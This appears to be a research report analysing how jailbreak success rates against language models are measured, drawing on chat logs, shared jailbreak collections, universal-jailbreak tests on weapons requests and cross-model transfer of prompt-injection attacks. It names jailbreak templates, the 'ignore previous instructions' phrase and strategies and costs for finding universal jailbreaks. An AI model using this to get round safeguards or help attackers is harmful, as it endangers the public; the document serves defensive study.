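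The average ASR is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt succeeds, so it depends on which prompts the testers included. If they added 100 obsolete templates that never work to the test of model B, its average would fall by half, to just under 1%, but attackers would be no worse off. Nguyen and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. By their scoring model, the mean over eight attacks and three target models was 26.8%, but it fell to 24.7% when they also counted requests sent without any attack.

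Even an honest collection can be unrepresentative. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a commentary on errors in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, sets out a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that applies to template collections too. If testers have collected a share f of all templates in circulation, the error in their average is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of ASR across all templates, and ρ is the correlation between a template's ASR and whether the testers included it. If testers include a tenth of all templates, the standard deviation is 30 points and the correlation is only 0.05, the average is off by 0.05 × 3 × 30 = 4.5 points. It will be too high if testers favour templates with a reputation for working, and too low if they rely on old published ones that developers have already patched. The formula is the covariance identity again, with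 inclusion in the test in place of popularity.

The popularity-weighted ASR is the success rate of a typical attempt, but which attempts are typical depends on who is attacking. Zhao points out that two people running the same program can have different failure rates because they use it differently. Similarly, novices who copy the first template they find and specialists who write their own would have different q's, and therefore different success rates against the same model. A single figure for both groups would mostly reflect whichever group makes more attempts.

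The categories of request need weights as well. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse in each category of harm by the category's share of real use. If a model refuses 95% of requests in a category that makes up 2% of all queries, the requests it answers in that category make up 0.1% of all queries. If it refuses only 80% in a much rarer category, at 0.01% of queries, the result is 0.002%. The rarer category may still matter more if its answers could help someone kill many people. Weighting by frequency alone doesn't capture this, so Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to account for severity.

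Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons between categories of harm when the requests come from real use, but only as evidence of how often a model misbehaves in typical use. Such comparisons don't show that the model is more vulnerable to one kind of harm in any absolute sense. Zhao similarly distinguishes reliability, which concerns failures in intended use, from security, which has to allow for people trying to cause them. Someone determined to get a dangerous answer has no reason to choose templates in the usual proportions.

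The best-template ASR is the better guide to the danger from an attacker who can search the web for templates and test them. This attacker would succeed on 98% of requests to model B, regardless of which templates other people use. Maple and colleagues call this the strongest argument against their own proposal to report more than the best result. They agree that the best result should be reported, but reply that it leaves out requests that get a harmful answer only under other versions of an attack. In their test of 36 settings of another attack on Mistral-7B, the average ASR was 16% and the best was 81%, yet every one of the 100 requests got a harmful answer under at least one setting. Union coverage better describes what an attacker with time to try every setting could do.

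A best result can also be partly luck. Suppose testers try the 100 templates of model A on 50 requests each, and every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. There is about a 70% chance that at least one template succeeds on at least 7 of its 50 requests (14%), even though all the templates are equally good. Choosing the best template on one set of requests and measuring it on another removes this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as measuring a different quantity from choosing and measuring on the same set. They also warn that researchers use "Top-1" inconsistently, sometimes for the ASR of the best single template and sometimes for union coverage.

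### When the average is the right one

A plain average correctly estimates the danger in real use if the test prompts are a random sample of real attempts, because popular templates then appear in proportion to how often attackers use them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes close to this for misbehaviour in general, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series will misbehave after release. But the data include only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and exclude temporary chats and API traffic. People with something to hide may well prefer those routes, so jailbreak attempts could be underrepresented.

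Testers who have used every template equally often can still estimate the field rate if they know how popular each template is. Zhao describes the general method, importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then correct for this with weights. Here, each template's weight is n × qᵢ. In the example with 100 templates, a result from the popular template would count 30 times and a result from any other about 0.7 times. This requires a separate ASR for each template. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports ASR as a plain proportion but lets users break it down by attack, type of harm or system, so anyone with popularity data could reweight the results by attack.

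The average also works for checking whether a new version of a model has improved on a fixed set of tests, as long as nobody treats the result as a forecast of real attacks. Developers looking for unknown flaws have good reason to try many rare templates instead of repeating the popular ones.

Without popularity data, testers can say only that the field rate for the tested attacks lies between the lowest and highest ASR. For the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Vicuna, ASR ranged from 6% to 100%, as measured by their scoring model, with an average of 47%.

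When there is no reason to think that popular templates work better or worse than others, the average ASR is a reasonable estimate of the expected field rate, but the actual rate can be much higher. Suppose that on model B the popular template is equally likely to be any of the 100. In 99 cases it is one of the weak ones, and the field rate is about 1.7%. In the remaining case it is the one that works on 98% of requests, and the field rate is 30.1%. The mean of these 100 possible rates is exactly the average ASR of 1.97%, although none of them equals it.

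## How concentrated real prompts and shared templates are

The popularity-weighted attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many real attempts use each template, which testers rarely know. Two kinds of public data help estimate this: chat logs, which record what people and programs sent to a chatbot, and collections of jailbreaks that people shared on forums and websites. The logs are highly repetitive, but most of the repetition has nothing to do with jailbreaks.

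### Ordinary prompts

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. They collected it in a little over a year, from April 2023, by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations.

Naous, Laban and colleagues wanted to use the log to train models that imitate human users, but repeated prompts got in the way. For *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), they counted seven-word sequences in people's opening messages and inspected the most frequent ones by hand. One prompt, with small changes in its input, began 81,196 of 478,498 English conversations, or 17%. That is about nineteen times the share of RockYou users who chose 123456. Removing all the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations, so this one prompt accounts for more than four fifths of those removed.

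Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, applied a cruder rule to almost the same conversations. They dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the log. They did the same with WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, after removing everything already in the first one. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, cleaned a different log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a free service where about 210,000 people used various models between April and August 2023.

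| English part of the log | Rule for removing a conversation | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Naous and colleagues) | Near-duplicate of a recurring prompt | 478,498 | 384,336 | 20% |
| WildChat (Suh and colleagues) | Contains a common seven-word sequence | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36% |
| WildChat-4.8M, new conversations only (Suh and colleagues) | Contains a common seven-word sequence | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 76% |
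| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Schneider and colleagues) | Same message more than three times, or same first or last 25 characters | about 777,000 | about 295,000 | 62% |

The first two rows describe nearly the same data, but one rule removes almost twice as much as the other. The broader rules remove conversations that merely start the same way. "I want you to act as a" is seven words long, and if more than 100 people used it, Suh and colleagues' rule would delete all their conversations, whatever role they asked for. The rule for LMSYS-Chat-1M is broader still, since "Write a short story about" is already 25 characters long. Part of the jump from 36% to 76% also comes from the size of the log, because both rules require a sequence to occur more than 100 times, which is more likely among a million conversations than among half a million.

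These figures provide little direct evidence about jailbreaks. Suh and colleagues used a version of WildChat-4.8M that leaves out 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the full log, that automatic filters had marked as toxic. Those conversations probably included many jailbreak attempts.

### Scripts and people

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) called a conversation in WildChat-4.8M "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the log shared its exact first 500 characters. They found 774 of these shared openings, which begin 39% of all conversations. The ten most common begin 16.7%, and the most common one begins 200,698 conversations, or 6.3%. On the RockYou list, the ten most common passwords cover 2.05% of users.

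Most of these prompts seem to have been sent by programs. The most common one sets up a playful character for a group chat in an online game. Others ask a model to translate recipes into French, label terms in financial texts or check whether a web page is a job advertisement. Nine of the top ten arrived in sudden bursts after September 2024. The exception is the second most common, which asks for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney.

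Three of the ten prompts begin by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Shen and colleagues list this wording as a jailbreak technique, but here it introduces film descriptions and job advertisements. Anyone who counted jailbreaks by searching the log for this phrase would include more than 72,000 harmless conversations from these three prompts alone.

A script can send the same prompt thousands of times, so the share of conversations that use a prompt can be far larger than the share of people who do. If one address had sent all 81,196 copies of the most common prompt in the first WildChat log, that prompt would account for 17% of the English conversations but only one of the 204,736 addresses. In WildChat-4.8M, 0.17% of the addresses sent about 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the log. Hicke and Tomlinson set aside these 3,099 addresses before comparing users because each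 had sent more than 161 conversations or had appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. The other 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each.

Counting addresses instead of conversations removes only some of the distortion. Many people may share an address, one person may have several, and scripts can run from many at once. In WildChat-4.8M, the number of active addresses rose sharply at the same times as the number of conversations, and it stayed abnormally high even after Hicke and Tomlinson filtered out all the templated conversations.

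Both counts are useful for jailbreaks, because the share of attempts determines how many harmful answers a model gives, while the share of users determines how many people get them. If one person runs a template 10,000 times, a defender could deal with it by closing an account, but closing one account wouldn't be enough if 10,000 people each tried the template once.

### Seven jailbreaks in a real log

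Zhao and colleagues also searched WildChat for jailbreaks, which is the closest these data come to a direct count of jailbreak use. For the seven most prominent jailbreaks, they recorded how often each occurred, how many users had tried it and how often either of two toxicity filters flagged the model's response, which they counted as a success.

| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Responses flagged |
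|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The top two of these seven account for 63% of the 9,845 uses. Narotica has the most uses, but Do Anything Now has two and a half times as many users. A defender would start with Narotica to stop the most attempts, or with Do Anything Now to reach the most people.

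The table also allows a small test of whether popular templates succeed more often. The average success rate is 54.6% if each jailbreak counts equally, 51.8% if weighted by uses, and 43.7% if weighted by users. The equal-weight average therefore overstates how often a typical attempt succeeded, and overstates the typical user's chances by more. The covariance between popularity and success is negative, as it was for the invented model C, whose developer had blocked the most popular template.

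Do Anything Now produces the whole effect. Without it, the average is 61.1% and both weighted rates are about 63%. Its low score has at least two possible explanations. It may have stopped working partway through the year. OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023, and the share of toxic responses in WildChat fell sharply from then on. Or people may have used it for different things from the other jailbreaks. Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan appear from their names to be meant for sexual content, which the filters readily flag. Do Anything Now is a general-purpose jailbreak, and an answer about picking a lock, for example, might not have set off a toxicity filter.

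The seven jailbreaks can't show how concentrated jailbreaking was in the whole log, because there is no count of the others. They can be roughly compared with toxic messages in general. At least one filter flagged 10.46% of users' messages, or about 276,000. Even if every use of the seven was in a flagged message, those uses would make up less than 4% of flagged messages. Many users simply asked for something toxic, and others pasted a jailbreak at the start of a conversation and carried on without repeating it, so the rest of the flagged messages can't be assumed to contain rarer jailbreaks.

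The user counts for the seven templates add up to 1,297, so at most 0.6% of the addresses in WildChat tried one. OpenAI's moderation filter classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, so the table mostly describes people who wanted erotica. People looking for help with a weapon or a computer attack might choose quite different templates.

### What people post

Researchers know far more about the jailbreaks people share. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from fourteen sources between December 2022 and December 2023, including three forums on Reddit, six servers on the chat platform Discord and three websites. They classified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, based on their tags or where people had posted them. FlowGPT, a website where users share prompts, supplied 405 of these jailbreaks, the most of any source. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost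 perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 (79%) did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. The other 171 accounts must have posted about half of the collection, excluding the 81 prompts from sources that don't identify the poster. Twenty-eight accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific refined and shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

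To see which jailbreaks were versions of each other, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, where 1 means identical, and used an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. This gave 131 families, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine members. A typical small family came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days. Large families came from 24 accounts on average, appeared in seven sources and lasted 208 days.

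Even the largest families involved fairly few accounts. The eleven largest, in the order Shen and colleagues list them, had 40, 39, 39, 35, 32, 22, 24, 14, 16, 16 and 7 accounts posting them. The leading family involved 5% of all the accounts that posted jailbreaks. The eleven counts total 284, so at most 35% of accounts posted anything from these families, and fewer if some accounts posted from more than one. The remaining accounts, at least 65%, shared only jailbreaks from outside the eleven, so the spread of accounts across families is heavy-tailed.

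These shares don't measure popularity, though. Every user of a website has to choose a password, and a leaked list records all the choices. But thousands of people can copy a jailbreak that was posted once, and there is little point in posting it again. A collection of posts therefore overrepresents new prompts and variations compared with plain reuse, and probably makes jailbreaking look more varied than it is. The WildChat figures fit this. In the collection, 39 accounts had posted prompts from the family that contains the original Do Anything Now prompt, but 531 WildChat users had tried a prompt of that name. Similarly, 22 accounts had posted prompts from the family that includes Alphabreak, while 72 WildChat users had tried Alphabreak itself.

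Collections also miss prompts that people keep private. Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. But one family, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its authors had asked others not to share the prompts in public, where developers might notice them. Two of the eleven largest families appeared only on FlowGPT, so a researcher watching only Reddit and Discord would have missed them.

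Where people share jailbreaks can also change quickly. Reddit and Discord supplied most new jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites. Some users on those sites had begun to publish a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so their customers didn't need to copy a prompt or even know which jailbreak they were using.

### Votes on JailbreakChat

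Vote counts measure popularity better than post counts do, because one text can receive many votes. JailbreakChat let only logged-in users vote, and it ranked templates by net votes (votes for minus votes against). In June 2023 the top template was Dev Mode v2. Because users could change their votes at any time, Piet and colleagues treat the net vote as a signal of how well a jailbreak had worked up to that point.

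Their simulation of novices uses the vote histories of 76 templates to create a stream of jailbreak attempts for testing detection systems. A template's share of a day's attempts in this stream reflects only its votes, not how often people used it.

Votes could differ from use in either direction. Someone who runs a template every day for a month still has only one vote, and many visitors never log in. The net vote also doesn't show how many people voted. A template with 100 votes for it and none against has the same net vote as one with 1,000 for and 900 against, although far more people must have looked at the second. The site listed the highest-scoring templates first, so an early lead may have brought a template more visitors and therefore more votes. That would have concentrated votes more than differences in quality alone would have, and it may well have concentrated real use in the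 same way, since people looking for a jailbreak saw the same page.

### What counts as the same jailbreak

Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks are hardly concentrated. The WildTeaming project broke down 16,854 adversarial prompts from real users into tactics, the separate techniques a prompt combines, such as giving the model a role or presenting the request as fiction. It found 5,688 clusters of tactics, and even the most common made up only a small fraction of the total. But in a 2025 red-teaming challenge, where participants tried to break a model's safeguards, 51% of the dialogues belonged to one broad family, which suggests more concentration.

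These results can both be correct because the two projects counted different things. Merging exact texts into templates, and templates into families, can raise the share held by the largest group or the top ten groups but can never lower it, so jailbreaks tend to look more concentrated at each step. If 51% of attempts belong to one family, the min-entropy is at most 1 bit, compared with 6.5 bits for Yahoo! passwords. But that family may contain thousands of different texts, and someone who knows only the family still has to find or write one that works.

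Tactics are harder to compare with the rest because a prompt can contain several of them, whereas a template belongs to one family. Two people may combine the same five tactics in completely different words, and someone who changes one tactic in a popular template may leave 90% of its text unchanged. People can therefore use a large number of tactics while relying heavily on a few templates.

The number of distinct jailbreaks depends on how prompts are grouped. The WildChat table counts Do Anything Now as a single jailbreak. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by wording alone, and five of their eleven largest families have "dan" (the usual abbreviation) or "betterdan" among their ten most characteristic words. Their similarity threshold of 0.5 was also a practical choice. A lower one would have linked more prompts and could have produced fewer, larger families.

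Exact matching has the opposite problem, because people add their own request to a template, so two complete prompts can differ even when both users copied the template word for word. Comparing only the first 500 characters, as Hicke and Tomlinson did for ordinary prompts, avoids this if the request comes at the end. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected average 555 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 2,000 characters in English, so the first 500 would usually fall within the template. But the match still fails if a user changes one name in the opening line.

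The template is the most suitable unit for the comparison with passwords, with near-copies counted together and the request left out, because a person without special skill can copy it from a website and reuse it. Exact texts are better for predicting what a simple blocklist will catch. Broad families are more useful for training a model against a whole style of attack, but counting them reveals little about how many attackers share a text.

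### Who copies

The password comparison assumes that many attackers use a known template unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online, and they see a strong influence from social media. This is good evidence that copying happens, because it comes from what people sent to a model. It's weaker evidence that most people who try to jailbreak a model use copied prompts, because an exact copy of a famous text is easier to recognise in a log than a prompt that someone wrote from scratch or reworded thoroughly.

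It is also unclear whether the people who copied were novices. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. People who found a free research chatbot on a site for AI developers were probably more experienced than most, and some of them still pasted in ready-made jailbreaks. Novices seem likely to rely on such texts at least as much, since they have less experience to draw on, but we can't tell from the log which users were novices.

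In the Copilot data, individual users changed their habits very little over six months. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from the start. If jailbreak users are even somewhat similar, a popular template could remain in use long after better ones have appeared, and newcomers would bring in the replacements. But the Copilot conversations were ordinary ones, and someone whose jailbreak stops working has a stronger reason to change than someone looking for a recipe.

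### From public data to commercial services

Forum posts show which prompts people share, and votes show which ones they say worked. WildChat records the prompts people used, but on a service quite unlike the ones most people use. It was free and anonymous, and its users had agreed to let everything they typed be published. People planning crimes therefore had reason to avoid it, while the anonymity gave people a reason to use it for erotica they didn't want tied to an account in their name.

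Even ordinary conversations differ between WildChat and Copilot. Among each service's least active users, creative writing accounts for 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, and programming accounts for 14.5% and 5.1%. Hicke and Tomlinson advise against treating WildChat as typical of how people use chatbots. Their warning applies even more to jailbreaks, where the seven best-known examples involve at most 1,297 users.

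The jailbreak data are also old. Almost 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were aimed at GPT-3.5, and JailbreakChat stopped adding templates after May 2023. People may still share and copy jailbreaks in much the same way, but these templates, and how common each one was, date from models that have long since been replaced.

The popularity-weighted ASR requires each template's share of jailbreak attempts on a commercial service, and none of these sources reports it. The company that runs the service is in the best position to measure it. It would have to match incoming prompts against known templates, count attempts and accounts separately, and estimate how many jailbreaks the matching missed. Without that estimate, it would know which known template was most popular, but not whether that template accounted for half of all attempts or one in a hundred.

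## How far one template reaches across requests and models

In 2023, the best jailbreak templates worked on nearly every request and on models from several companies. Today, how widely they work depends mostly on which model an attacker chooses.

### The templates of 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 templates on GPT-3.5, five from each of the eleven largest families in their collection. Fifteen had an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.95 on that model, and five of those also exceeded 0.95 on GPT-4. People had written these templates for ChatGPT, but the templates also worked on other companies' models.

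| Model | Developer | ASR with no template | Average ASR | Best-template ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM2 | Google | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | Zhipu AI | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |
| Dolly | Databricks | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |

On PaLM2, the templates raised the attack success rate by only 2.7 points on average compared with using no template, but the best one raised it by 38 points. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the templates barely worked. On Dolly, even the best template added only 8 points, because the model refused so few requests without one.

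The best templates also worked on requests that GPT-3.5 normally refused. Without a template, it answered fewer than 1% of the questions about fraud. The average template raised this to 63%, and the best one got an answer every time.

Shen and colleagues then tested 129 templates drawn at random from the smaller families, which allows a rough check on whether popular templates work better.

| Templates tested on GPT-3.5 | Average ASR | Share above 0.8 | Share above 0.95 | Best |
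|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 from the eleven largest families | 0.685 | 67% | 27% | 0.998 |
| 129 from smaller families | 0.644 | 39% | 12% | 1.000 |

Templates from the large families were more than twice as likely to exceed 0.95 as those from small families. The averages hide most of this difference because the large families' weak templates also scored lower. Their 18 templates below 0.8 averaged at most 0.32, compared with at least 0.44 for the 79 from small families.

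This is some evidence that popularity and success went together in 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share a template and write variants of it once it has worked. If so, success causes popularity. But family size is a poor measure of use, and in the WildChat log the jailbreak with the most users had the lowest success rate. Sixteen obscure templates also scored above 0.95, so a template did not have to be popular to work on almost everything.

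### FAR.AI's tests of July 2026

The most direct recent evidence on universal jailbreaks comes from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking of four leading models. They built complete templates by combining techniques from a pool of 67, most of which came from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They drew 1,000 templates at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500.

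Timm and colleagues adapted the public techniques instead of copying prompts verbatim, because they expected companies to have patched the widely circulated ones. They also excluded methods that adjust a prompt in response to the model's answers. Their results therefore describe newly assembled, fixed templates, which differ a little from those a novice could find on a website.

The 360 requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technically specific requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Without a template, the models refused nearly all of them, even when Timm and colleagues made each request ten times. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.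 In the earlier test, GPT-3.5 had answered 41% of the "forbidden" questions without a template, so a success in the newer test is much better evidence that the template caused the model to answer.

Timm and colleagues tested the templates in three stages because running every template on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each template on eight requests from a domain, and it had to succeed on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests, and it had to succeed on half. They tried the remaining templates on all 72 requests, and called a template universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them (54 requests) in at least one domain.

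| Model | Universal among 1,000 random templates | Universal among 500 expert-guided templates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 templates.

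An expert's template was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had included techniques that usually work and left out those that usually don't, without tailoring the templates to any model or domain. Expert templates were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one. The expert's experience helped exploit the same weaknesses more often but did not reveal new ones. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, the success rates of the expert and random templates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

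Nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, although ten of the expert's templates had been universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Filters may explain much of this. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, but hardly any requests about explosives or cyberattacks.

The judge may be another reason. A response counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed, and Timm and colleagues checked the verdicts against human labels on 600 responses. The graders counted 2.3% of real failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology they missed a third of real successes. If they missed a third of every template's successes, a template that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The one-third estimate rests on only 60 biological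 successes, and ten templates did qualify on Grok 4.3, so the threshold could be reached. Still, the counts in the table are probably too low, and a zero for biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### Counts beside averages

Timm and colleagues show average ASRs only as points on a chart, but the number of universal templates implies a minimum average. A template that succeeds on 75% of requests in one domain and on nothing elsewhere has an ASR of 15% over all five domains. If the 63 universal templates on Grok 4.5 each had that ASR and the other 937 never worked, the random templates would average just under 1%. A developer could truthfully report an average of 1% while 63 templates each succeeded on most requests in a dangerous domain. For the expert's templates, the minimum average is about 12%.

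The same ambiguity affects the figures for newer models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with these four models, and at least two of the companies have since released successors. Some of these are covered in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions. In November 2026, the tracker listed a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. These figures are averages over attempts and do not show how many universal jailbreaks exist.

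### What it costs to find one

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues consider this too simple, because a real attacker needs only one, and because ten slight variations of one template amount to a single weakness. Their fuller estimate imagines an attacker who tries templates in random order, gives each a cheap trial on eight requests, and confirms only the promising ones on a total of 103:

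cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a template passes the short trial, and N is the number of templates the attacker expects to try before confirming a universal one. R corrects for overlap between successful templates. It equals 1 if they have nothing in common and grows as they share more techniques. If a tenth of templates pass the trial, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per template on average, instead of 103.

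Outside biology, the estimate for Grok 4.5 ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranges from $307 to $581 in the same two domains. An attacker who skipped the cheap trial would pay between $719 and $954 on Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where no universal jailbreak turned up, the calculation gives only a minimum, about $14,200 per domain. Changing the assumptions changed the dollar amounts a good deal but never the ranking of the models.

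These prices cover only model use by someone who already has FAR.AI's software. A beginner would also have to collect the techniques and build the graders, which would take more time and perhaps more money. But a template has to be developed only once, since the first user can share it with everyone else.

The tests have other limits. A single red-teamer chose the expert templates, and another might have chosen better or worse ones. Outside reviewers disagreed about whether some requests on chemistry and explosives were clearly harmful. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable to more determined attackers.

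### From one model to another

FAR.AI's tests compare how many templates work on each model. Researchers have also tested whether the same attack works on several models, by rerunning successful attacks from two large competitions held on Gray Swan's platform. Participants attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. Many of the attacks were instructions hidden in a document or message that the agent would read (indirect prompt injection). The competition attacks are therefore only partly comparable with jailbreaks typed into a chat window, but no other public data involve so many people attacking so many models.

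*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the earlier competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Most successful attacks worked only on one task and one model, but some worked widely with little change. The clearest example is a template in which only the harmful task varied. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the tasks tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%, and two models from other companies in 33% each. Yet the template would not be universal on any of these models under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and under a simple majority rule it would be universal on only Gemini 1.5 Flash.

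The later competition drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then picked 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others.

Attacks transferred far more often from robust models to weaker ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. The earlier competition had shown the same pattern.

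Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, repeats succeeded at least half the time. A transfer rate of 44% is therefore not much lower than the success rate of some attacks on their original target. However, participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks may have transferred well because participants had already tuned them to several models.

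Dziemian and colleagues looked for universal attacks by grouping nearly identical texts that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. They found five groups containing 117 attacks in total, at most about 4% of the successful attacks they compared. The largest group had 63 attacks and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. The other four each covered between three and eight scenarios.

Four of the five groups each came from a single participant, so four people contributed 98 of the 117 attacks. Contributions to the competition as a whole were also very uneven. By contrast, the password 123456 is common because huge numbers of people think of it independently. The competition suggests that few people come up with a universal template, and that such a template becomes common only if they share it, which competitors had a reason not to do because they were playing for prize money.

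### Thirty published attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of ordinary jailbreaks. It tested 30 attacks from the research literature against ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge. Thirteen of the attacks reached an attack success rate of at least 70% on six or more models, and the strongest exceeded 90% on up to eight.

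| Model | Average ASR over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models. Half of the 30 attacks never worked on it. But one worked on 82% of requests and another on 51%, and these two account for nearly half of its failures. The other 28 worked on an average of 5% of requests.

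One attack also failed to transfer between two models from the same company. It succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 but on none to GPT-OSS-120B. It also succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B, so someone who had tested it on either Qwen3-14B or GPT-5.1 would have expected it to work on almost any model.

An "attack" in this comparison is a method for producing prompts, not necessarily a fixed template. Sixteen of the 30 attacks produce a prompt in one go, while six keep revising it based on the target model's answers. These six can succeed on many models even if no single prompt does. The ten models are also mostly older than those in FAR.AI's tests, and they don't include the two most robust models from those tests.

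### Why jailbreaks transfer

Although companies train their models separately, they may all train refusal on similar examples and so leave similar gaps, which would explain why one jailbreak can work on several models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose a deeper cause. Before answering, a language model converts the prompt into long lists of numbers, called an internal representation. If a jailbreak exploits a flaw in that representation, it should also work on other models that represent prompts in a similar way.

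To test this, researchers combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests and ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open models from three families. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on one model was the mean score of that model's ten answers. The prompt counted as a success on another model if at least one of the other model's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

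They measured how alike two models were with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that neither model's refusals could affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and recorded these as links. If A is the set of links in one model and B the set in the other, then:

similarity = links in both A and B / links in A or B or both

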